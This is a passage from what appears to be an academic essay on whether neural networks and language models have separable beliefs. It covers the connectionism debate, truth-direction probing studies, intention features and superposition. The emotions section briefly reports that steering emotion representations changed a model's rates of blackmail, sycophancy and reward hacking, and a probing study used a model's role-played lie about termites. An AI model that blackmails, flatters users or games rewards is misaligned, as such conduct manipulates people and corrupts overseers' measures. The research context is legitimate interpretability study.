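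Network A also calls for caution because nothing in its training required it to store sixteen separate facts. In the researchers' code, scales, fins and gills each switch on two of the eight units for the predicate, while fur, paws and legs each switch on four, and fleas six. One rule therefore gets all sixteen propositions right. For a fish, the answer is "true" if two of these units are on, and for a dog or a cat it is "true" if four or more are on. The rule also matches the network's answers to two propositions it wasn't trained on, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false). The network may not have learned exactly this rule. But a person who accepted "Dogs have fur" only as an instance of a general pattern couldn't lose that belief on its own either. Although Network A is a reasonable model of someone who has noticed a pattern, it is a poor model of Henry, who has to remember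 an arbitrary fact about his car keys.

The comparison between the two networks is also weaker evidence than it seems. Networks usually start training from random weights, and two that learn the same list from different starting points will typically end up with different weights throughout. Even swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the table of weights without changing what the network computes. Widespread differences in the weights are therefore likely whatever form the beliefs take. A fairer comparison would use properties that these changes don't affect. Yuan and Søgaard did this for Othello and found very similar board features in seven separately trained models.

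### Shared weights with separate effects

Ramsey and colleagues deny that Network A has separate beliefs mainly because it uses many of the same weights and hidden units whichever proposition it processes. Egan responds that the network may have no separate part that represents "Dogs have fur", but this would show that the representation has no causal role of its own only if a representation had to be a separate part to cause anything. Ramsey and colleagues give no argument for that requirement.

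A memory with two weights is enough to show the gap. Let its output be the first input times the first weight, plus the second input times the second weight. We want it to store two items, so that the cue (1, 1) produces 2 and the cue (1, −1) produces 6. The weights (4, −2) do both:

4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2

4 × 1 + (−2) × (−1) = 6

These weights are the sum of (1, 1), which stores the first item, and (3, −3), which stores the second, so each weight holds a share of both. But when the cue for the first item arrives, the second item contributes 3 × 1 + (−3) × 1 = 0, so it doesn't affect the output even though it is stored in the same weights. The second item can also be deleted on its own. Subtracting (3, −3) changes both weights but removes only that item, since the remaining weights (1, 1) still produce 2 for the first cue and now produce 0 for the second.

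Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, answer Ramsey and colleagues with a counterexample. They take the argument to assume that when certain nodes and connections are active, everything they encode is active too. Egan describes their network as a very simple distributed one in which a single representation can come or go. A defender of the original argument has objected that the features that act separately in this network are not really distributed. The two-weight memory avoids this objection because each item uses both weights.

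This result depends on the cues we chose, which are at right angles to each other. If the cue for the second item is instead (1, 0) and we store that item as (3, 0), the combined weights are (4, 1). The first cue then produces 5 instead of 2, because the second item adds 3. How separate the effects of stored items are therefore depends on how much their cues overlap.

Haybron (2000), in *The Causal and Explanatory Role of Information Stored in Connectionist Networks*, distinguishes distributed storage, in which a network spreads one item over many weights, from superpositional storage, in which the same weights hold many items. Haybron argues that if there is any problem with explaining a network's behaviour by particular stored items, superpositional storage causes it. This seems right, because an item spread over a thousand weights that store nothing else would be as easy to delete as a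 node in a semantic network.

Egan adds that a cause can be discrete in one science without being discrete in a lower-level science. Molecular geneticists treat the gene for sickle cell anaemia as a single cause of the disease. Biochemistry may have no category for the complicated structure that makes up the gene, but nobody concludes that the gene has no effects. Similarly, a belief might be a single cause even if the theory of units and weights has no category for whatever realises it.

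The analogy with genetics is limited because geneticists can identify the gene and compare people who have it with people who don't. Someone who says that beliefs are discrete at a higher level needs a comparable way to pick out a belief. Ramsey and colleagues acknowledged that beliefs might be discrete in this way, just as a word processor may scatter one sentence over many memory addresses and still be able to erase that sentence alone. They had no proof that their networks lacked a hidden code of this kind, and said that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. But they thought their critics had to show that such a code was likely.

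### Activation patterns as beliefs

A hidden code might be in the activations. Smolensky (1988), in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism*, holds that the individual variables in a network stand for fine-grained features below the level of the concepts people consciously use. If so, we shouldn't expect a single unit to mean "dogs have fur", and we should look at patterns over many units. When Network A processes that proposition, its four hidden units have the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Several critics told Ramsey and colleagues that the belief could be the point these values define in a four-dimensional space.

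In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark considers the same idea for larger networks. The philosopher Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to discredit ordinary talk of beliefs, yet he describes networks that represent quite specific situations, such as a mouse eating sesame seeds. If a creature behaves in ways as complex as ours, and a region of its activation space represents that the mouse is eating sesame seeds, Clark can't see what more the creature would need in order to believe that.

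Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last longer than activation patterns. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when you weren't thinking about it. They add that a network has at most one activation pattern at a time, whereas a person has a great many beliefs at once.

The point about lasting beliefs is correct, but it does not apply to occurrent beliefs, and Egan sees no reason to expect one account to cover both. Like Chalmers, she would look for occurrent beliefs in the activations and lasting ones in the weights. The point about one pattern at a time is weaker now. A single vector in the Othello network encodes the status of every square, with different directions for different squares, and a transformer keeps a separate vector for each earlier token in its input.

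A more serious problem seems to be that Network A also has an activation pattern for "Dogs have fins", which it classifies as false. So a pattern unique to a proposition shows at most that the network is processing that proposition. For the pattern to be a belief, the output unit would also have to classify the proposition as true.

Some critics suggested that a lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. A sugar cube is soluble even when there's no water nearby, and Network A is likewise disposed to reach a certain point whenever it receives "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues accept that such dispositions last but object that they aren't separable, because we can't make sense of the claim that the disposition concerning the hotel, and not the one concerning the train, helped to produce the verdict on the butler. The two-weight memory is a partial answer to this,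 since we could say exactly how much each stored item contributed to its output on a given occasion.

Clark thinks it unrealistic to expect regions of activation space within a single network to match the contents of everyday beliefs, and he doesn't rest his own case on them. He cites the odd and very selective deficits that brain damage can cause, in which abilities we think of as single, such as recognising faces, break up into parts that nobody would have predicted. In his view, when we say that someone believes something, we are commenting on a whole body of skills and likely responses, and the belief may have no vehicle smaller than the whole organism. He still thinks that individual beliefs cause individual acts, so he needs some other way to say which belief caused which act.

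### A test for the belief that did it

In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich describes Clark's proposed test, on which a belief caused an act if the person would not have performed the act without the belief. For example, someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but would still have dialled without the belief that cats have fur. The test distinguishes the belief that caused the call from the one that didn't, without requiring anyone to find a separate inner state for each.

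Stich objects that Clark's test fails in cases like Clouseau's. Suppose Clouseau's belief that the train was out of service led him to conclude that the butler was lying. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. By Clark's test, the belief about the train was not a cause, although it was the only one of the two beliefs that led him to the conclusion. The argument from causal explanation started from such cases, and they are not unusual, because people often have several beliefs that would lead to the same conclusion.

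We can fix the test in an artificial network. Suppose a model reaches Clouseau's conclusion. We run it again with the information about the train removed, but hold whatever carries the information about the hotel at its original values, so that it can't compensate for the loss. If the conclusion disappears, the model was using the train information to reach it.

But this repair requires us to find the hotel information and tell it apart from everything else, because otherwise we can't hold it fixed. Clark hoped to do without separable states, but we seem to need them in the cases that matter most. They don't have to be separate parts, and could instead be directions in activation space. On this reading, the last premise of the causal argument looks true. When a person or a network acts on one belief and not another, something that carries the first must be active in a way that something carrying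 the second is not. But this doesn't show that the two beliefs are stored separately.

### What belief talk commits us to

Dennett rejects the demand for separate inner states, in keeping with his interpretationism. He gives the example of a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early. It's natural to say that the program wants to get its queen out early, and doing so helps predict its moves. Yet the program contains no rule or representation to that effect.

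Suppose the chess program gives higher scores to positions in which its pieces can reach more squares. On an empty board, a queen in the centre can reach 27 squares, a rook 14 and a bishop at most 13, so moves that free the queen will tend to score well. The "desire" to free the queen has no state of its own, because a programmer who wanted to remove it would have to change how the program values mobility, and that would also affect how it uses its rooks and bishops.

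The example shows that a useful ascription need not correspond to a separate state, but it may not answer the causal argument. Alice had two reasons, and we could ask which one led her to act. There is no such question about why the program moved its queen, because its "desire" to get the queen out is just its preference for mobility under another description. Fodor can reply that the program has a tendency rather than a desire, and that his theory was about desires that take part in mental processes.

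Egan takes a position between Fodor and Dennett, which she calls minimalism. She holds that beliefs are inner states that cause behaviour, but that common sense doesn't specify how they cause it or what they consist of. Part of her evidence comes from developmental psychology, where children can ascribe beliefs competently by the age of six or seven but show no sign of having an opinion on whether beliefs have separate structures behind them. Minimalism still rules out explaining a robot's behaviour by its beliefs if Martian scientists move its limbs and mouth by remote control, however human the robot seems. Bogdan (2015) also denies that common sense implies a definite architecture of the mind, and goes further than Egan. He thinks common sense is a practice for gaining and sharing information from and about other people, rather than a theory of the mind.

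The developmental evidence doesn't settle the matter, because people can be committed to things they have never thought about. Someone who says that Alice went in for the assistant and not for the e-mails is committed to whatever must be true for that to be so. If the causal argument is sound, this includes two states that can be active separately, and a child who says such things is committed to them too, despite having no opinions about weights and activations.

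Martin Davies argues for a similar commitment about concepts. Someone who knows that Oscar and Elmer are both bachelors can infer that each is unmarried, and uses the same grasp of what a bachelor is both times. Davies thinks this requires a single inner state that operates in both inferences. Many distributed networks seem to lack such a state. In an example of Smolensky's, the patterns for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar have only a family resemblance. Egan gives Davies the same answer, that common sense includes no view about what grasping a concept consists in.

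Even if common sense does require a separate state for each belief, and we turn out not to have such states, it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but Copernicus did not show that they don't exist. By contrast, phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought was released by burning, doesn't exist. Ramsey and colleagues had to hold that beliefs would be more like phlogiston than like planets, and they admitted that this was a judgement call.

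Stich later gave up on the step from "common sense is wrong about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs", which he says requires a theory of what the word "belief" refers to. If it refers to whatever fits nearly everything we say about beliefs, a few mistakes in what we say would show that beliefs don't exist, and the same standard would rule out most of what science now recognises. If it refers to some natural kind that we have been talking about all along, beliefs could exist even if we were wrong about almost everything we say about them. Stich came to think that no theory of reference is correct for such cases, and that the claim that there are no beliefs is probably neither true nor false. This is a good reason to ask which of a network's states are separable rather than whether it has "real" beliefs.

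### More beliefs than a network has room for

The remaining difficulty for the one-to-one view is that Chalmers's p-or-q beliefs alone are too many for a finite network to store separately. For instance, someone who believes that Paris is in France would presumably agree that either Paris is in France or whales are fish, and any other sentence could replace the one about whales.

If a network can have or lack each of n beliefs independently of the others, it needs at least 2ⁿ overall states, one for each combination. A network that stores its weights in B bits has only 2ᴮ possible settings, so its weights can't hold more than B independent beliefs. With seven billion weights of 16 bits each, B is 112 billion. Take forty unrelated sentences, such as "whales are fish" and "Rome is north of Oslo", and let q be any selection of them joined by "or". There are 2⁴⁰ − 1 such selections, or about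 1.1 trillion. Joining a single belief to each q with "or" therefore yields about ten times as many beliefs as the network could store separately.

The beliefs in question aren't independent, because nobody who accepts that Paris is in France could sensibly reject "Paris is in France or whales are fish". A critic may raise this as an objection, but it doesn't help the one-to-one view. If a network can't lose the second belief while it keeps the first, the second isn't functionally discrete.

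Denying that people hold such contrived beliefs doesn't help either. Most people believe that the Eiffel Tower is heavier than a bicycle, though hardly any of them have ever thought about it. If we didn't count such beliefs, we would have far fewer beliefs than we normally suppose.

The usual answer is to distinguish explicit from tacit beliefs. A belief is explicit if the system has a state with that content, such as an inner sentence. It is tacit if the system has no such state but would readily arrive at the content from what it represents explicitly. Fodor similarly distinguishes core cases, which are episodes in mental processes and need a symbol, from derivative cases, which don't. A single explicit belief about Paris can then support any number of tacit ones, and the one-to-one view applies only to explicit beliefs.

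This answer works, but it has serious drawbacks. Egan observes that nobody has explained how a tacit belief could play a part in a mental process. A removal man might keep a wardrobe off a glass table because he believes that the glass would break, though he never thinks about it. If he acted on a tacit belief, then people can act on beliefs that have no state of their own, and the causal argument no longer shows that beliefs need one. Fodor's defenders could say instead that he must have formed the inner sentence "the glass would break" without noticing. They would then have to make the same claim, usually without independent evidence, whenever someone acts on a belief they never thought about.

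The answer also removes an advantage the theory seemed to have over neural networks. Ramsey and colleagues refused to count a network's dispositions as beliefs because dispositions aren't discrete. But Egan points out that models with inner sentences can't store all of a person's lasting beliefs either, and must treat most of them as dispositions. The belief that kangaroos are marsupials might well be one of these. If Fodor can count such dispositions as beliefs, it's hard to see why a network's dispositions shouldn't count too.

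The word "readily" restricts tacit beliefs to the easy consequences of explicit ones. Without this restriction, anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would believe all the theorems that follow from them, including those that nobody has proved. But the restriction also means that tacit belief comes in degrees and may depend on how someone asks a question and how long they wait for an answer.

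Finally, it may be hard to tell which beliefs are explicit. "Dogs have legs" was on Network A's training list and "Cats have legs" wasn't, but the network processes both by passing a string of digits through the same weights. If one is tacit, there seems to be no reason to call the other explicit. With a large language model, a researcher could try to tell by intervening on the activations. Suppose a probe can decode both "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Europe" from them. If changing the first also changes the second, but not vice versa, the belief about Europe probably depends on the belief about France. If each can change without the other, there is some reason to call both explicit.

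## Evidence for single directions that stand for single attitudes

To change a model's belief about Lyon, an experimenter must first find what in the activations marks a statement as one the model accepts. The main candidate is a truth direction, along which the activation vectors for true statements extend further than those for false ones. If a model has one, an experimenter can tell from a single number whether the model takes a given statement to be true. This supports the one-to-one view less than it seems to, because the same direction serves every statement and so can't be what distinguishes one belief from another.

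### How to find a truth direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied three sizes of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. They recorded the model's activations as it processed simple sentences, one at a time, that were clearly true or clearly false, such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" (true) and "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" (false).

A sentence produces a separate activation vector at every layer and every token, so the researchers had to choose where to look for a representation of truth. They asked the model to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false. Then they replaced its activations, one place at a time, with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". Replacing activations in three groups pushed the answer towards "true". The first group was over the name of the city, and the second already encoded the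 answer. The third was over the end of the statement, where the model has processed all of it, so they looked there.

Their probe is very simple. They average the vectors for the true statements, average those for the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

If the activations for true statements average (2, 1) and those for false statements average (0, 1), the direction θ is their difference, (2, 0), in which the second unit has zero weight.

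The next step is to test the direction on topics it wasn't trained on. In the two larger models, probes trained only on sentences that compare numbers classified Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. The two sets of sentences have little in common except that each contains both true and false sentences.

The truth direction must contain something beyond the plausibility of the text, since probes trained on text that was merely likely or unlikely did worse than chance on some of the datasets where probable sentences tend to be false. In ordinary sentences about cities, truth and the probability that the largest model gives the text correlate at 0.85. For negated sentences the correlation is −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", which would make the sentence false.

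Finally, Marks and Tegmark intervened. They showed the model a few translations labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by one without a label. At the end of that statement they added θ if it was false and subtracted θ if it was true. They measured how much of the normal gap between true and false statements this closed. Suppose that the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones. If adding θ raises the average for false statements to 0.4, the effect is

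(0.4 − (−0.4)) / (0.6 − (−0.4)) = 0.8

where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements just like true ones. In the middle-sized model, a direction found from statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85 on false statements and 0.97 on true ones.

Logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, classified the translations about as well as the difference of averages, but the direction it found from the same sentences had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52. So a probe can be accurate without finding the direction that most affects the model's output. The direction found from likely and unlikely text was a poor classifier overall, yet it had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, so an intervention can succeed along a direction that doesn't stand for truth. These effects may arise because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 for the Spanish translations,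 but Marks and Tegmark list this result among the questions they couldn't answer.

### The problem with "not"

The first probes of this kind failed on negated sentences. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true from false statements from a model's activations, with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the statements included "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". Their later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reports that accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negations to a set of common facts, even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

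Marks and Tegmark found that in layer 12 of Llama 2 13B, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities is roughly perpendicular to the direction that separates true from false negations of those statements. The two directions are opposite in earlier layers and aligned in later ones.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation with two directions instead of one. They approximate the activation vector for a statement as

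â = μ + τt_G + τpt_P

Here μ is the average vector for the statement's topic, τ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is 1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for all statements. Along the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, true affirmative statements score higher than false ones, but among negated statements the false ones score higher.

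This produces the failure. For example, if we leave out μ and set t_G to (1, 0) and t_P to (0, 1), a probe trained only on affirmative statements will find their sum, (1, 1).

| Statement | Vector | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal is in India (true) | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Bhopal is in Peru (false) | (−1, −1) | −1 | −2 |
| Bhopal is not in Peru (true) | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
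| Bhopal is not in India (false) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 |

The direction (1, 1) separates the affirmative statements perfectly and gives every negated statement the same score. A longer t_P makes the result worse. If t_P is (0, 2), the probe's direction becomes (1, 2), and it misclassifies both negated statements, scoring the true one 1 − 4 = −3 and the false one 3. This would explain accuracies below 50%. It would also fit what Marks and Tegmark saw across layers, if t_P is longer than t_G in early layers and shorter in late ones.

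Bürger and colleagues tested t_G mainly on an eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3. When they scored affirmative and negated statements together along t_G, the AUROC was 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier built on t_G was about 94% accurate on topics left out of its training. The researchers found a similar pair of directions in models from Google and Mistral, but ran no interventions.

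The second direction has raised doubts about whether any of this resembles belief. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* remarks that a truth direction that went mostly unused would be very different from anything in our own mental life. But t_P may be less strange than that. In the table, the second number is 1 whenever the statement mentions India and −1 whenever it mentions Peru, with or without "not", so it shows whether the statement would be true if the "not" were removed. Someone who wants to know whether Bhopal is not in India will naturally consider first whether it is in India, so a record of that answer is useful. Marks and Tegmark suggest a more deflationary reading, that such a direction tracks how closely two things are associated, as Bhopal and India are.

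### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether the trouble with negation came from the probes or the models. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, using eight versions of Llama. The probes failed on all six topics with the smallest Llama 2, succeeded on four with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and succeeded on all six with the largest instruction-tuned model. The kind of probe made little difference in the middle-sized and larger models. Bao and colleagues conclude that capable models, but not weak ones, have a consistent truth direction.

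However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe barely better than chance would have passed. A control experiment gives firmer evidence. When they replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 with random numbers, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 with the real weights. Simple probes can't create a truth direction where there is none, so the structure must come from the model's training.

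The probes also generalized from plain statements to answers. On a set of trivia questions, 55% of Llama 3.1's answers were correct. Among the 80% of answers that a probe classified as true, 64% were correct. This is an improvement, but a much smaller one than we would expect if the probe could tell whether the model knew the answer.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) makes it harder to speak of *the* truth direction. Researchers trained a probe on several kinds of truth at once, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process on what remained. The first five directions, all at right angles to one another, each separated true from false with high accuracy in every domain. The researchers also found directions that worked in one domain but fell towards chance in the others, and these narrow directions steered the model's behaviour better than the general ones.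 If a model has five equally good general directions, the correspondence at the level of directions is many-to-one, because several states mark the same distinction between true and false.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) report in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual questions and in later layers for reasoning. Merely instructing a model to judge whether a statement is correct changed the geometry and how well the probes generalised.

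Some of this instability may come from how a model has to answer rather than from what it judges. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, separate a model's internal judgment from its verdict, the "Yes" or "No" it produces. They fitted a direction w to the question "Is the proposed answer correct?", where it reached an AUROC of 0.815. The AUROC fell to 0.650 when they asked "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" about the same answers.

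They then compared the activations for a single input under different instructions. The differences lay mostly in a small number of directions, typically about eight. If E is a matrix with these directions as its columns, each of length one and at right angles to the rest, then

w′ = (I − EEᵀ)w

is what remains of w after removing the part that lies among them. With w′ in place of w, the AUROC under the negated question rose to 0.802, almost as high as for a probe trained on that question (0.805). They hadn't used this question to find E, nor did they need to know which answers were correct to do so.

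The table of statements about Bhopal shows the same geometry. There, w is (1, 1), and if E consists of the single column (0, 1), then w′ is (1, 0), the general truth direction. Bürger and colleagues negated the statement, whereas Jang and colleagues negated the question and left the input unchanged.

The recovery was larger for other judgments. For judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, negating the question lowered the AUROC to 0.504, and the correction raised it to 0.827. For judgments of whether a reply is safe, the figures were 0.480 and 0.891. In some cases the model gave conflicting verdicts on the same input when the question was negated, but the corrected direction still agreed with its verdict on the ordinary question. So the model seems to have an occurrent judgment that it can fail to express, although the tests covered only models with up to 32 billion weights,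 which are small by current standards.

### A mark that every belief shares

Even if all these results hold up and a model has a stable truth direction, that direction identifies at most the type of attitude, such as belief, and not its content. If the model's activation vectors for "Bhopal is in India" and "The moon orbits around the Earth" have the same projection onto the direction, the projection alone doesn't show which statement the model accepted.

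The formula of Bürger and colleagues approximates the activations for "Bhopal is in India" and "Paris is in France" by the same vector, μ + t_G + t_P, because both statements are true, affirmative and about the location of cities. Whatever distinguishes Bhopal from Paris is in the error that the fitting procedure minimizes. This error is substantial, because the two truth directions account for only about a tenth of the variation in the raw activations.

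In Strawman's terms, a truth direction is a candidate for the belief box, but not for the sentence inside it, because it would be a component of every belief the model has. In the Othello network, by contrast, each direction concerned a particular square and so had its own content.

A defender of the one-to-one view can still reply with an analogy to a list whose owner ticks each sentence they accept. The ticks all look the same, but each applies to one sentence, and the owner can erase it without changing the others. Similarly, Marks and Tegmark changed the vectors at the end of one statement, and the position of those vectors determined which statement the change applied to. If we define a state as how far the vector at a given position extends along the truth direction, each state carries a single judgment.

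This version of the one-to-one view covers only occurrent judgments. A model that isn't processing text about Bhopal has no activation vector at the end of a statement about it, so there is nothing to mark as true. The results of Jang and colleagues suggest that models form part of the judgment when asked for it. A probe of the activations reached an AUROC of 0.741 before the model was asked whether a proposed answer was correct, and 0.812 afterward.

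It is also uncertain which kind of attitude the truth direction represents. Bürger and colleagues tested their classifier on lies that a model told while playing a role. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites and tells a buyer who asks about pests that it doesn't know of any. The classifier separated the clear lies from the clear truthful replies with 94% accuracy. But the house is fictional and the reply is false only because of the description in the prompt, so the direction seems to mark what is true according to the text. A person who judged the agent's reply this way would be going along with a story rather than forming a belief about termites.

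*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) provides some evidence that a model can have one direction for truth and another for what a character would endorse. The paper examines false claims that people in a past era believed. A probe that separates claims those people believed from claims they considered false points almost at a right angle to the truth probe. However, according to the paper, truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

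### The four criteria applied to truth directions

An internal state can meet the four criteria in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* to different degrees, so it can be more or less belief-like. Truth directions meet some of the criteria well and others poorly.

To count as accurate, a probe must be right about most statements on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Probes easily meet this standard on simple facts. But researchers can only test them on settled facts, where the true statements are also the ones that are easy to verify online or that most Westerners believe. Bao and colleagues concede that their probes probably pick up an overlap between fact and widely accepted belief.

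Accuracy is also an odd standard for a probe of belief, because a probe that gives the right answer where the model is mistaken has detected something other than the model's beliefs. A better comparison is with the model's own judgments. Jang and colleagues made this comparison by fitting a direction to the verdicts models gave under the ordinary question, right or wrong. After the correction, this direction still recovered the model's assessment when the model's verdict under the negated question expressed the opposite.

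Coherence requires that the beliefs we attribute to a network be consistent with each other. Someone who strongly believes that Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that it isn't. They should also give the same answer about "the cup is to the right of the dog" as about "the dog is to the left of the cup". Early probes failed on negation, but later ones mostly pass. AUROC, the usual measure, is a weak test of coherence. If a probe gave every true statement a probability of 0.9 and every false one 0.8, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but its probabilities for a statement and its negation would add up to 1.7 instead of 1.

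Coherence alone also can't show that a direction marks belief. In 2022, Burns and colleagues trained probes to satisfy a form of coherence without using any labels. Levinstein and Herrmann objected that many properties satisfy it. For instance, a direction that marked what is true in some other possible world would be just as coherent as one that marked what is true in ours.

Uniformity requires that the same method of reading beliefs work for every subject, from cities to numbers. The evidence is mixed, since a general direction exists alongside narrow ones, and results depend on both the instructions and the layer. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* treats this criterion as a practical one. A model that tracked truth separately for each subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but there would be no single representation to read.

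Uniformity is in tension with the one-to-one view, because the more statements a truth direction works for, the more attitudes depend on that one direction. A model that completely failed the uniformity criterion might have a separate direction for each proposition, as the Othello network has for each square, which would fit the one-to-one view much better.

Use requires that the state play the role of a belief in producing the model's output. Interventions show that truth directions affect whether a model labels a statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". But believing that umbrellas keep people dry involves more than labelling that sentence correctly. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* gives the example of a model that must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple before going out in the rain. If pushing its representation of the umbrella sentence towards falsity made it choose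 the newspaper, we would have much better evidence of use. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* reports that Goldstein and Levinstein also consider the evidence on this criterion unclear.

### Intentions and the planned rhyme

Even a perfect truth direction would give no information about what a model wants or intends, and philosophers disagree about what would count as a desire. Refusal is not clearly a simpler case, since researchers first linked it to one direction and later to several.

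The best-developed proposals concern intention. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* discusses work by Williams, who draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman to list the features of intentions. Intentions have the function of making the world match their content. They can concern the distant future, and their content can be abstract enough that many different outcomes would satisfy it. They involve commitment, so they should be consistent with one another and resist reconsideration. They are also central to planning.

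One candidate is the function vector, which induces a language model to perform a particular task. For example, if a prompt contains several words paired with their opposites, a model will usually continue the pattern. To construct the vector for such a task, researchers identify the attention heads (the separate parts of the attention mechanism) that contribute most to success at it, average each head's output over many examples, and add up the averages.

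The other candidate comes from circuit tracing, in which researchers replace parts of a model with substitutes that give nearly the same outputs but use far fewer active features. They can then map how the features affect one another. In 2025 Anthropic applied the method to a model writing a rhyming couplet. The feature relevant to intention is the one for the planned rhyme word, which directly affects the probability the model gives that word.

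Williams argues that function vectors and features of this kind meet some but not all of the conditions for intention. Both can represent abstract contents. For example, a function vector can represent the instruction to give the opposite of a word, which "cold", "small" and "late" could each satisfy.

Unlike truth directions, which supply a kind of attitude without a content, these candidates have content. A function vector's content is its task, since different tasks have different vectors, but we have to work out from its effects what kind of attitude it is, if it is one. The rhyme word is harder to classify. If the model plans to end a line with "night", the feature for "night" is only a concept, whereas an intention needs a whole proposition, such as that this line will end with "night". The rest of the proposition would have to come from how the feature is connected to the model's output.

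The feature might also be a prediction. In a model trained to continue text, raising the probability of "night" could be a way of expecting the word or of aiming at it. An experimenter might distinguish the two by testing for commitment, making another rhyme slightly more likely halfway through the line. A mere expectation should shift to the new word at once, but someone who intends to write "night" will normally stick to it unless the new word is much better, and will choose the earlier words to lead up to it.

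### Emotions

Hope and fear are propositional attitudes too. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues identified representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model than most of those in the truth experiments. Altering these representations changed the model's rates of blackmail, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly). Related emotions had similar representations, and the model represented the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's.

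*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) applies the four criteria to these findings. Use has the strongest support because the interventions changed behaviour, but this doesn't show that the representations jointly guide attention, memory and readiness to act, as emotions do. Uniformity is not yet established. The representations carry over between speakers and stories, but nobody has shown that one method of reading them works across subject matters. Coherence has partial support from the similarities between related emotions, although it isn't clear what consistency would mean for states that don't entail one another. Accuracy has no direct counterpart because emotions are appropriate or inappropriate to a situation, rather than true or false.

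The main problem for the one-to-one view is that a direction for fear, like a direction for truth, may not distinguish between attitudes with different contents. A model that fears it will fail a test and a model that fears it will be switched off could both score highly along the fear direction. Zare also doubts that an emotion is a single vector, and describes fear as a family of states that vary with context. Content matters even for naming the emotion. In Zare's example, anger and indignation can be equally unpleasant and intense, but anger responds to a slight against oneself, while indignation responds to the violation of a norm.

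## How components are shared among many contents

A direction for truth or fear can be part of many attitudes because it marks only what kind of attitude each one is. Attitudes also share the components that make up their content. A single neuron may respond to city names, dates and computer code, so it can't be the state that carries a belief about any one of them. Specific beliefs could still depend on combinations of components, so it matters how the network combines them and whether it loses information in doing so.

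### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron responds to one visual feature, such as a dog's snout. Some neurons in real networks come close to this, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one that responds to city names, date formats, proper names and words from programming languages, depending on the context.

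Some of this mixing is harmless. Suppose that a layer has two units and encodes rain along the direction (0.6, 0.8), as in the first example of a feature, and wind along (0.8, −0.6). Both units respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. If rain has strength 2 and wind has strength 1, the activation vector is (2, 1). Its projection onto the rain direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and its projection onto the wind direction is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1, so we recover both strengths exactly.

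Elhage and colleagues point out that nothing in a transformer's residual stream favours directions that line up with single units. Someone could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. Other layers apply a function to each unit separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with single units, though they often don't.

Superposition is a bigger problem, because the features outnumber the dimensions and their directions can't all be at right angles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a strong version of the hypothesis, in which real models have far more features than dimensions. This is possible because a space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. The features then interfere, so one active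 feature looks like slight activity in many others. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) warns against equating superposition with polysemantic neurons. Superposition may cause some polysemantic neurons, but the example of rain and wind has two of them without any superposition.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training tiny networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

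### Three features in two dimensions

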